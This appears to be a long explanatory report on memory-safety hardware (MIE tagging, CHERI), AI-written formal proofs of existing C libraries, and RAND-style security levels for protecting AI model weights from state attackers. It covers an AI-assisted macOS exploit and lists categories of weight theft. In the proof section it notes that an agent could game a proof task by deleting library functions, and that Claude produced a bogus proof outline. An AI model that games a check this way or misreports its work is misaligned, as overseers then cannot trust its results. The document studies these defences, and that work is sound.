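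### Calif's exploit of a protected Mac

In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit of its kind against a Mac kernel protected by MIE. The exploit used two vulnerabilities to give a user with no special rights full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 processor. Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April, Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, and Josh Maine built the tools. They had a working exploit by 1 May.

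iClarified's *Researchers Bypass Advanced macOS Security Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that building the exploit took five days. That figure leaves out some preparation, because Calif had already been exploring how AI could help to build exploits that work despite memory tagging. The company also says it found this route by accident. One success cannot show how long the next would take.

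Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and assisted throughout the work. Calif says the model found them quickly because they were of known kinds, but had more difficulty getting past a protection as new as MIE on its own, so people did much of that part. Christoffel's *New macOS vulnerabilities were exposed by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, told the Journal that Mythos could not have managed the attack without human experts. Duong also said that the model was good at reproducing documented techniques but had not yet shown that it could invent new ones. Anthropic has since released newer models, so this limit may no longer apply.

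Michał Zalewski, a former Google security researcher who reviewed the work, considered it significant because macOS is one of the hardest targets. He also thought some of the excitement about Mythos might be overblown.

Calif delivered a 55-page report to Apple in person, and Apple said it was checking the findings. MacRumors reported in *Apple Alerted to macOS Security Vulnerability Uncovered With AI Tool* (2026) that macOS 26.5, released the same week, already credited Calif and Anthropic with finding a kernel flaw, but it could not tell whether that flaw was one of these two. macOS 26.5 probably did not contain the complete fix, because Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) wrote in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* in July that the fixes were available in macOS 26.6. By then Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March.

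Accounts differ on whether the exploit defeated MIE or avoided it. In May, Calif wrote that MIE "can be evaded" with the right vulnerabilities and "was never meant to be hacker-proof". By July, its researchers were calling their work the first public "bypass". The headline on the technology blog Daring Fireball (2026) used "circumventing". All these descriptions fit tag checks that worked as designed but did not cover what the exploit did. Apple was able to fix the problem with a software update, which also suggests this, although software can sometimes compensate for a fault in a chip.

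The owner of an attacked Mac loses control of it whether the attacker defeats the tag checks or avoids them. The difference matters to everyone else, because a general way to defeat the checks would make many old memory errors exploitable again at once. An attacker who avoids the checks needs a new flaw of the right kind each time.

Calif's result also does not contradict Apple's tests, which ran exploit chains against iPhones. Calif's exploit starts from an account on the Mac, whereas spyware must first get into a phone from outside. But the result weakens the case for relying on surviving flaws being rare, since a small team found two useful ones without setting out to look for them.

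### CHERI puts limits in the pointer

CHERI replaces the ordinary 64-bit pointer with a capability of 128 bits plus one validity bit. The capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory the program may access through it, and permissions such as whether the program may write there. seL4's capabilities are similar in principle, but the kernel checks them when a program makes a request, whereas a CHERI processor checks capabilities at every memory access.

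A CHERI pointer to the 16-slot table from before includes the table's start and end, so a request for slot 20 fails every time, whatever is stored there. A program can make a new pointer with narrower limits, for example to give a library access to only four slots, but it can never widen them. If an attacker overwrites a pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the validity bit and the pointer stops working. This protection is deterministic, meaning that it doesn't depend on chance or on keeping a value secret.

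By default, CHERI protects freed memory less well than tagging does. An old pointer to that memory still has valid bounds, so it still works after the allocator has given the memory to another part of the program. Closing this gap requires revocation, in which the system finds old pointers and cancels them.

| Error | Tags, as MIE uses them | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow into the next block | Always stopped | Always stopped |
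| Out-of-bounds access to a block further away | Stopped unless the tags match | Always stopped |
| Use of freed memory | Stopped unless the tags match | Stopped only with revocation |
| Overflow inside one block | Not stopped | Stopped only if the software sets tighter limits |
| Logic flaw | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Every "always" in the table assumes that the allocator and the chip work correctly. Programs that divide up a large block of memory themselves also need care. Under CHERI, each piece starts with the limits of the whole block, and programmers have to narrow them.

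CHERI could also strengthen Rust programs, because it checks memory accesses even in unsafe code. The one vulnerability that Google found in Android's Rust was a buffer overflow in unsafe code, a type of bug that CHERI should stop.

### Moving old software to CHERI

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory paid 15 teams from companies and universities to move defence-related software to Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI board, over 12 months. Faily (2025) analysed their reports in *Biting the CHERI bullet*. One team moved a 216,650-line library by changing 39 lines and adding ten to set up the build tools. Faily thought that moving the software to Morello may have taken the teams less effort than moving it to a memory-safe language would have.

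Line counts leave out the time programmers spent finding the lines to change, which was sometimes long. Some code assumed 64-bit pointers, and so did a common build tool, which could not classify the new system correctly. Other software was missing. One team could not install a package because nobody had ported the Python libraries NumPy and SciPy to its operating system. Existing bugs in some drivers also crashed that operating system, because CHERI caught errors that had gone unnoticed on ordinary processors. Many teams did less than they had planned.

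Meignan--Masson and colleagues moved databases to both kinds of hardware and compared each protected program with an unprotected version on the same machine. The results are below.

| Program | Lines of C and C++ | Lines added for tags | Lines added for CHERI | Slowdown with tags | Slowdown with CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 281,000 | 61 | 140 | 1% | 5% |
| LevelDB, in memory | 93,000 | 13 | 12 | 7% | 53% |
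| MySQL | 4.07 million | 56 | Not moved | At most 6% | Not measured |

MySQL could not be ported to CHERI because it depends on OpenSSL, which had no suitable version. Across the full databases, the reported slowdown was up to about 10% for memory tags and 20% to 60% for CHERI, except for Redis, which handles relatively few operations per second. CHERI's pointers are twice the usual size, so fewer fit in the processor's cache. Programs that follow long chains of pointers slow down the most.

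The comparison is somewhat unfair to CHERI. The tagging tests ran on a commercial Ampere server, while Morello is a four-core prototype. Faily's teams also saw slowdowns, including one 35% loss of network throughput, but could not tell how much came from CHERI and how much from the board. A commercial CHERI processor might do considerably better, though it would still have to store the larger pointers.

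### How many flaws would CHERI stop?

Faily found that, by default, CHERI appears to mitigate only two of the ten most important types of weakness on a public list. Use-after-free, at the top of the list, was not one of them. Such lists often mix memory errors with logic flaws, so this count does not show what share of memory errors CHERI stops. That share depends on how many of a program's flaws are out-of-bounds accesses and how many involve freed memory. Revocation has become faster, but Faily thought using it would probably break compatibility with some old code, and compatibility is one of CHERI's main attractions.

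The two evaluations provide little evidence about resistance to attack. None of Faily's teams had set out to make its product secure, and most tested only whether the software still worked. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) examined security more directly in two operating systems built for CHERI. It found that a program could obtain capabilities meant to stay in other, isolated parts of the software. One cause was a flaw in the dynamic linkers, which connect programs to their libraries. A processor can enforce every capability correctly and still fail to isolate a program that has received too many of them. seL4 has the same weakness when a designer assigns the wrong capabilities.

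Stopping a program can also cause harm. Faily points out that an attacker who cannot take control may still be able to trigger a crash, which could be dangerous in a vehicle. Developers therefore have to decide how the system will recover when the hardware stops a program.

### Chips on sale in 2026

Memory tagging is already available in commercial servers as well as in Apple's devices, and a tagging system called ChkTag is coming to x86 processors. Devices with older chips don't get the tag checks, although Apple's memory allocators also protect earlier iPhones.

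Buyers of CHERI have much less choice. In October 2026 Meignan--Masson and colleagues wrote that it was available only on research hardware. SCI Semiconductor is the company closest to changing this. Its ICENI chips include microcontrollers, the small processors inside machines and appliances. It raised £5 million in September to scale up production, according to Today's Startup News (2026). In November Hackett (2026), in *SCI Semiconductor*, still described the company as "developing" the chips. Small devices are a sensible place to start because many run C code that nobody will rewrite and some never receive updates, but microcontrollers won't protect phones or data centres.

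### Raising an attacker's cost or removing the cause

Neither tagging nor CHERI removes flaws from the source code. In the *a*/*r* model, *a* and *r* stay the same, and what changes is the share of flaws an attacker can use. Call this share *s*. If an attacker finds *n* flaws before the defenders do, and each is usable independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

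Suppose a protection makes 99% of memory errors useless to an attacker, so *s* is 0.01. An attacker who finds ten errors has about a 10% chance that at least one works. If easier search lets the attacker find 300, the chance rises to 95%, even though the protection is just as effective against each error.

Finding hundreds of flaws is now realistic. Apple's September 2026 updates fixed 273 CVEs across its systems, a number that Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) linked to AI-assisted discovery. Not all of these were memory errors, and attackers can no longer use them on updated devices. But a flaw that Apple could reasonably call extremely rare in 2025 may not be hard to find when models search the whole system.

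AI can also reduce the work of turning a flaw into an exploit. Much of the value of a protection like MIE comes from the months of specialist effort needed to get past it, but Calif needed about a week once it had the bugs. MIE still had value in that case because the attack required specialists, which limits who can attempt one, and because failed attempts may leave crash reports. That value will fall if models learn to do the specialists' work.

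On a correctly working CHERI system with tight limits, *s* is zero for out-of-bounds accesses. The formula then gives zero for any *n*, so an attacker who finds a thousand such errors can still only cause crashes. This guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's costs, so cheaper search doesn't weaken it. The attacker would have to turn to logic flaws, freed memory or mistakes in the operating system, for which *s* is still above zero.

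MIE stops overflows into neighbouring blocks of memory, however many AI finds, as long as neighbours always have different tags. It is more exposed to AI searching for flaws where it relies on random tags or on the rarity of the flaws it cannot stop.

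## Proofs written by AI for existing libraries

Chip protections such as MIE and CHERI leave flaws in the code but limit what attackers can do with those flaws. A proof rules out the kinds of flaws it covers, but the developers of seL4, CompCert and lean-zip wrote new programs with a proof in mind. In 2026, AI models began to prove properties of existing libraries whose authors had not planned for proofs. Owners of old code may therefore be able to get some of the benefit of a rebuild without replacing it.

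The effort needed to write proofs fell quickly. In 2025 an engineer at the verification company Galois used Claude Code to turn an old research paper into Lean definitions and theorems. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent completed many complex steps alone, but the project probably took longer than it would have by hand because the agent sometimes misunderstood a concept and built further work on the mistake. About a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

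### From a fuzz test to a theorem

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a formal-methods company, turn existing fuzzing harnesses into theorems. A harness is a short program that passes a fuzzer's data to some of a library's functions. Open-source projects had already supplied these harnesses to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing their libraries.

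They first compile the harness and the library into a single RISC-V program, with added checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes. Their software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, then generates the statement to prove, so nobody has to write a specification. If B is the program, x the input and e everything the operating system might do in response, the statement is roughly

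for every x smaller than 64 MB and every e, B(x, e) ends normally

A Claude agent writes a proof that the program ends normally on every file up to a size limit, meaning that it doesn't crash, make a memory error, fail one of its own checks or run forever. The proof is written in Rocq, a proof tool similar to Lean, and Rocq's core program checks it. By comparison, Google's 200 million fuzzing attempts on giflib would cover less than a twentieth of all possible four-byte files.

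If some input can crash the program, the statement is false and can't be proved. The agent then repairs the library, the software generates a new statement for the repaired version, and the agent proves it. An agent could cheat by removing the library's functions so that it does nothing and never crashes. To discourage this, the researchers penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every patch.

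Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses, or entry points, totaling about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). For cJSON, a library that reads and writes JSON, 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C, compared with about 24 for the first seL4 proof. Much of the difference probably comes from proving facts about machine code, which includes the standard C library and the added checks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical proof size of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

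Writing so much text is expensive because AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. At ten tokens a line, the finished proofs alone would come to 1.8 billion tokens, and failed attempts probably used many more. Lim and colleagues list token cost first among the things that have to improve.

The work exposed hundreds of bugs in libraries that OSS-Fuzz had already been testing. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try because large inputs slow them down. OpenNET mentions logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Repairing a library this way keeps all the old checks that a rewrite might lose, and users don't have to switch to a new library.

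Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the zlib format. For this library, at least, a proof did not require a rebuild like Kim Morrison's lean-zip.

### How much of each library the proofs cover

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object that a harness makes a poor specification. Its author only wanted to feed data to the library quickly, so the harness usually calls a few functions in one fixed order. In their invented example, a library reads data in pieces. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, and a proof of this sequence succeeds. But the library compares each request with the total size of the data instead of the amount left, so an ordinary program that reads twice can read past the end of the data.

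They also examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. On average, the harnesses called 22.1% of the functions each library offers to other programs. The researchers then had AI agents write broader harnesses, which try any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. These called 89.3% of the functions on average.

| Library | Use | Functions called by the fuzz harness | Functions called by the broader harness |
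|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| zstd | Compression | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap | Capturing network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | Reading and writing data | 6.5% | 100% |
| Varnish | Speeding up websites | 0.7% | 71.7% |

These percentages are a crude measure of what the theorems cover. One function may run much of a library's internal code, so a proof whose harness calls 6.5% of the functions can cover far more than 6.5% of the code. But a harness may call a function with only one of its many possible settings. Ordinary testing with the broader harnesses found new bugs, which is more telling than the percentages, although Lim and colleagues don't say how many there were or how serious they were.

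Nobody has yet proved the broader harnesses free of crashes. A proof can follow a fixed sequence of calls from start to finish, but it can't do that for every possible sequence. It needs an invariant, a fact I about the library's state that meets three conditions:

- I is true at the start.
- If I is true before an allowed call, it is still true afterwards.
- If I is true, no allowed call causes an error.

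Together these conditions rule out errors in sequences of any length. In the invented library, the invariant (I) would be that the reading position never passes the end of the data, and the faulty check breaks the second condition. Real libraries need much more complicated invariants, and finding them is closer to the work that took seL4's developers years.

The model of Linux covers only programs with a single thread, so the theorems do not apply to libraries running in several threads. They also do not show that a library gives correct answers unless the harness tests for this, for example by compressing data, unpacking it and comparing the result with the original. Most logic flaws cause no crash, so a proof that curl never crashes would probably have missed most of its 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026.

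### Why a proof covers only one build

Each theorem is about one sequence of machine instructions. Compiling the same source with a different compiler or setting, or for a different processor or C library, produces different instructions, so a flaw may appear in one build but not another.

Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, gives an example in C++. A program stores the number 123 just after an array, then runs a loop that fills the array with zeros but goes one step too far and overwrites the 123. When Category Labs compiled it with optimisation, the program reported 123 although the memory held 0. The C++ standard does not define what happens when a program writes outside an array, so the compiler could assume that the loop had not changed the 123. A build without optimisation would probably have reported 0.

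Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, a larger C library than the one in its proofs. Anthropic's repairs to the source code protect those users too. The proofs also give them some confidence, but no guarantee, because a flaw in the source would usually have shown up in the RISC-V build.

Zellic, the firm that audited Ubuntu's Rust tools, is trying to extend such proofs to x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a complete single-threaded program built with glibc. The proof covers every run of the program from launch to exit, and Zellic believes it is the first of its kind. AI models and human experts completed it together about six weeks after the project began.

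Leip shows how much harder x86 is by comparing two versions of the function that checks whether two pieces of text match. The version in Anthropic's simpler C library has 14 instructions on RISC-V. The glibc version Zellic had to handle has 316, with 45 jumps. Zellic's theorem also assumes one specific processor model and that requests to the kernel for memory always succeed, and it allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up. The theorem shows that such proofs are possible on x86, but it covers far less software than Anthropic's project.

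In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presented proofs of stronger properties for libsignal, the encryption library of the messaging app Signal, as compiled for 64-bit Arm. The researchers did not modify the library. They proved, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a theft. Real security properties of old code can therefore be proved, at least where experts have already worked out what "secure" should mean.

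### Precise statements expose bugs that review misses

Category Labs started proving parts of Monad in early 2025, before AI agents were much help. Monad's computers agree on a list of transactions before carrying them out, so the design must guarantee in advance that each sender will still be able to pay the fee. Proving that it does took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of such a proof, cutting the time to less than a week.

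The design was sound, but the C++ code that implemented it had a bug. A separate change, merged just before, had altered what the program recorded when it read an account's balance, and the new fee check did not allow for that change. One machine on the test network crashed, and the developers fixed the bug long before Monad's public launch.

In June 2026 Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty code and the design document and asked for a review. Claude missed the bug in repeated trials. The company then supplied a formal statement of what the function should do. Claude first produced a bogus proof outline, but found the bug when told to look for a counterexample. A second bug, undefined behaviour in code that calculates checksums of stored data, emerged only during an actual proof. Claude had also missed it when the request named the general type of error.

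In the first case, the precise statement exposed the bug before anyone attempted a full proof. Asking a model for an input that makes a statement false is narrower than asking whether anything is wrong, and the model can check each possible answer. Category Labs now asks for counterexamples before proofs, because agents sometimes spend days trying to prove something false.

These trials were small, and Category Labs warns against firm conclusions. Claude found some other bugs without a formal statement, and newer models found one bug by ordinary review that earlier models had found only with a proof. Opus 4.8 is also no longer Anthropic's best model. But in Anthropic's project, attempts at proof also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed.

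### Who checks what the proofs mean?

When AI can write proofs easily, the hard part is deciding what to prove. Andrews and Zhang (2026) ran into this problem in *Formalizing CPython*, when they had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean and prove theorems about them. At first they asked for at least one theorem about every function. All the proofs were valid, but a review found useful theorems for fewer than half of the functions it checked. One typical theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is true even of a function that always crashes.

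The project now uses a second agent to check whether a broken version of each function could also satisfy its theorem. By November, this review had passed 4,071 functions, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reports describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash CPython or corrupt its memory. The same check would have exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification, which the program still met after Fonseca and colleagues removed a protection.

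The copies can be wrong too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a benchmark in which Claude had to write a model of etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several servers. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the method etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In the same benchmark, models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real program.

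Tolmach and Klaus prefer to have a conventional program translate the code, because fixing a mistake in one translation rule corrects it everywhere. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of work, but the etcd example supports their view. The company has tried the approach on existing Rust code in Linux, and its *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports a proof that one part of Binder, a driver through which programs exchange messages, either accepts a message or returns an error, whatever bytes it receives. Anthropic, Zellic and DeepMind avoid translating source code by proving facts about the compiled program, though they still have to trust their models of the processor and operating system.

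People also need to read what they are trusting. DeepMind's 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. That ratio of one line in 250 is impressive, but 26,000 lines is still more than twice the length of the whole seL4 kernel. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should name the properties somebody has proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Readers used to assume that any property worth years of an expert's time was worth having, but that assumption no longer holds when an agent can produce thousands of theorems in a few weeks.

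The proof checker needs scrutiny as well. The Lean flaw that Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. One remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Keel* (2026) describes such a checker for proofs that accompany BPF programs, small programs that users load into the Linux kernel. When tested on about 64 million altered proofs, Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same test found at least five bugs in an existing checker that had not been proved correct.

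### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof of an old library applies to only one version of it. If a proof and its repairs remove every memory error and the developers then keep working as before, the number of errors in the *a*/*r* model, with *r* at 0.4, returns to half its old level after 1.7 years. The reset claim therefore applies to a one-off proof. If the developers repeat the proof before every release and ship nothing that fails, *a* drops to zero for the errors the proof covers.

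One of Category Labs' proofs is out of date. It showed that Monad gets the same result whether it runs transactions in parallel or one at a time. The proof was about a simplified version of the code and does not cover changes made since February 2025. The company is now adapting it to the current version.

People maintained seL4's proofs by hand, but nobody will edit 600,000 lines written by a model, so an agent has to repair or regenerate them. A project like curl, with about 11 changes a day, would need some 4,000 proofs a year for every harness if it checked each change, but far fewer if it checked only releases. Lim and colleagues point out that libraries that depend on the same code could share proofs about it to reduce the work. Someone also has to pay for the computing and review changes to the harnesses, and Anthropic's reports have already overloaded many of the volunteers who maintain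 these libraries.

### Does old code still need replacing?

AI proofs weaken the case for rewriting libraries like cJSON. The main reason to move such a library to Rust is to remove memory errors, and a repeated proof could do that without new code or new maintainers. For the build it covers, the proof would also give a stronger guarantee than Rust, which permits crashes and leaves unsafe code unchecked. But Rust protects every function on every processor its compiler supports, and the compiler checks each change within minutes. The better choice depends on how soon proofs cover more functions and the builds people use.

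Code that nobody designed for proof is still harder to prove correct. Python has no precise definition, so Andrews and Zhang have to infer what each function should do from what it does now. They had covered 16% of CPython by November. Anthropic also had Claude write a new Rust interpreter for a small part of Python, using Verus, a proof tool for Rust. The designer of a new program can choose a small set of features, state the rules before writing the code, and keep the parts separate enough to prove one at a time.

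A proof about a library does not limit the library's permissions. If the library still has a logic flaw that lets an attacker in, the attacker gets all the permissions of the program that uses the library. Reducing those permissions requires redesigning the system around the library, as Boeing's engineers did with the helicopter.

Galois wants to use AI-written proofs for the most critical components, such as those that isolate memory, control access or handle encryption. It has called for benchmarks of such proofs and for tools that work together, and lists AI infrastructure among the first things to protect. Prioritizing critical components makes sense because a proof is most valuable where many other parts depend on the result. But Galois's argument that attackers need only one bug also applies to everything outside the proved components. Anjana Rajan, head of the company Atalanta, said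 in a keynote at the seL4 Foundation's 2026 conference that every component can behave as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

Kry10, which builds an operating system on seL4, is less ambitious about proof. Its chief scientist, Martin Dehnel-Wild, argued at the same conference that the goal is to make an attack so costly that adversaries go elsewhere, and that wider adoption matters far more than stronger proofs. Dehnel-Wild also blames many of the field's remaining problems on its own habits, including over-promising and building tools that are painful to use. Aiming to send attackers elsewhere is sensible for most companies, whose attackers have easier targets, but it is less reassuring for the owner of something that an attacker can't get elsewhere, especially while AI is making attacks cheaper.

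The proof work on Monad also gave Category Labs an idea for a simpler way to guarantee fees. It would block fewer legitimate transactions, and its definitions and proofs would be less than half as long. The company has not adopted it, partly because the idea came after auditors had finished checking the existing design for launch.

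## What state attackers could do to an AI laboratory, and how well laboratories are protected

Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, so a state that wants to steal one has few targets. Training such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Most of that money goes into producing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

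### Why weights are hard to protect

An attacker needs only one copy of a model's weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, the thief then needs enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, or basic structure, which the weights may reveal.

Theft of a model's weights also can't be undone, because nobody can revoke the copy. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, and the thief can remove the model's safeguards. But the copy loses value as better models appear, so most weights probably need the strongest protection for only a few years.

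A company can't lock its model weights away, because it uses them every day. RAND lists five settings in which they need protection: training, research, the company's own use, public services, and installations run by other organisations. In February 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, both directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so the security of the model's weights depended partly on those three companies.

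Size is some protection, since the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Copying S bytes over a connection that carries b bytes a second takes

S/b seconds

Copying two terabytes takes under five hours at one gigabit per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. A company can therefore slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves its systems. A busy public service can't set the limit very low, though. If it sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the weights in six days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would get in the way of legitimate work.

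### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI laboratories. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined five security levels (SL), each meant to withstand the corresponding group and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Not specified |
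| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or looking for any easy target | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | 8 |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in the top group as comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. It assumes that these attackers' expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. By comparison, DARPA's red team had six weeks to attack each rebuilt aircraft.

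RAND warns against measuring security by the cost of an attack. A state that has already paid for its tools and hidden access can reuse them for little extra money. Making spyware "immensely more expensive", as Apple aims to do, is therefore a better defence against a company that has to recover its costs than against a large intelligence agency.

The number of layers matters less than whether they are really independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each layer has a 30% chance of failing. An attacker would get through two independent layers 9% of the time, four layers 0.8% of the time and eight almost never. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the attacker knows a flaw in something every layer relies on, such as the same kernel or processor. With n layers, the chance of a break-in becomes

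0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ⁿ

This never falls below 5%, however many layers the laboratory adds.

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal the weights, in nine categories. Attackers can run their own code on a laboratory's machines, steal passwords and other credentials, defeat the access controls, or bypass them by finding a less secure copy of the weights. Some methods are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Others involve eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks, entering buildings, compromising suppliers, and bribing or threatening employees, or planting their own. RAND included a method only if attackers had used it or something similar, or if several experts vouched for it. Eight were probably feasible only for states.

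### What SL5 would take

RAND's SL5 would require a laboratory to keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except when they are needed for a public service. The laboratory would also have to use in-house or extremely reliable suppliers, formally verify key hardware, and match the overall protection that the US government requires for Top Secret information. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected parts of the work to take years and to need help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely, with some believing that SL3 measures would stop any attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable group of attackers.

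Progress since then has mostly been in planning. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, wrote that the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states. Nevo knew of no facility that could both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against a state's highest-priority operations, and proposed that the government help build some, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

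The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, adds requirements to a US government catalogue of security controls. Weights would stay in enclaves, small isolated areas inside a larger isolated network. Each enclave would be in a single building and run only code that the laboratory had tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would hold even if every other protection failed, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

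Today's chips don't meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors rely on a separate, general-purpose processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so laboratories need to request them well in advance. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Another unsolved problem is detecting outside data designed to sabotage a model during training.

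Isolation conflicts with selling a model online. Thiergart and colleagues expect this conflict to matter less once AI can do most AI research, because a laboratory's best models may then be worth more for internal use than as a public service. That is plausible, but a laboratory that depends on income from customers would still have to keep some valuable weights on machines that serve the public.

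Even perfect protection for weights would leave a laboratory's methods exposed. RAND's companion study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), lists 44 ways to obtain the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

### What laboratories claim to withstand

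In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a security programme meant to protect the weights of its stronger models against most attackers who don't work for a state. It explicitly left out three kinds of attacker:

- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically
- about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown flaws
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access

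The last exclusion applies to the employees a spy would most want to recruit. Anthropic's stated protection therefore falls short of SL3, which includes protection against insiders.

Anthropic's published controls are sensible, and several match what Provos recommends. A second employee must approve access to weights, staff log in with hardware keys, and their devices run only approved programs. The company also limits outgoing data and rejects stolen credentials used from outside approved networks.

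The estimate of about ten groups is probably out of date. It depends on few attackers outside governments being able to find unknown flaws and combine them into a working attack. In May, Calif's small team announced that it had done both against a protected Mac, with help from Mythos Preview. Access to the strongest models was still restricted then, but each new release gives more people similar abilities.

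Anthropic has also narrowed some of its commitments. Until May 2025, the only insiders its policy explicitly did not promise to withstand were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A revision on 14 May extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). The change came just before the company had to meet the standard, which it put into effect later that month, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes.

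Earlier versions of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the new version contains "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. Anthropic now publishes security goals with target dates instead, so outsiders can at least see when it misses a date.

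One of those goals was a small trial of research under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company moved the deadline for the first phase in May 2026 from 15 May to 30 September, so that staff could work on broader security improvements. It had also become "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one or two years. In October it announced that it had built a prototype, had listed the controls it would need, and would soon run some models in isolated environments. It considered the goal broadly achieved, although it had not focused on the planned physical protection.

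Delaying an experiment to fix ordinary weaknesses may well have been the right choice. The longer timetable is more worrying. Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate the work of top research teams, including AI research, as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 for this situation, but they don't expect laboratories to be able to reach that level before 2028.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its security targets on RAND's levels. It recommends "Security level 2+" for models that could greatly help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. This is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. The framework recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. It doesn't recommend SL5 for any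 model.

This is stronger than Google DeepMind's earlier plan, which Nevo criticised in 2025 for setting only SL2 for models that could help someone cause mass deaths. But Google can accept less than the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for example because competitors protect similar models no better. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher level but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. Google says its actual security may often exceed these minimums.

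Google acknowledges that states might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks. It argues that stronger protection would hold back innovation too much, partly because automated defence could offset the harm from a theft. Open-source maintainers have been slow to patch the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, which makes this argument hard to accept.

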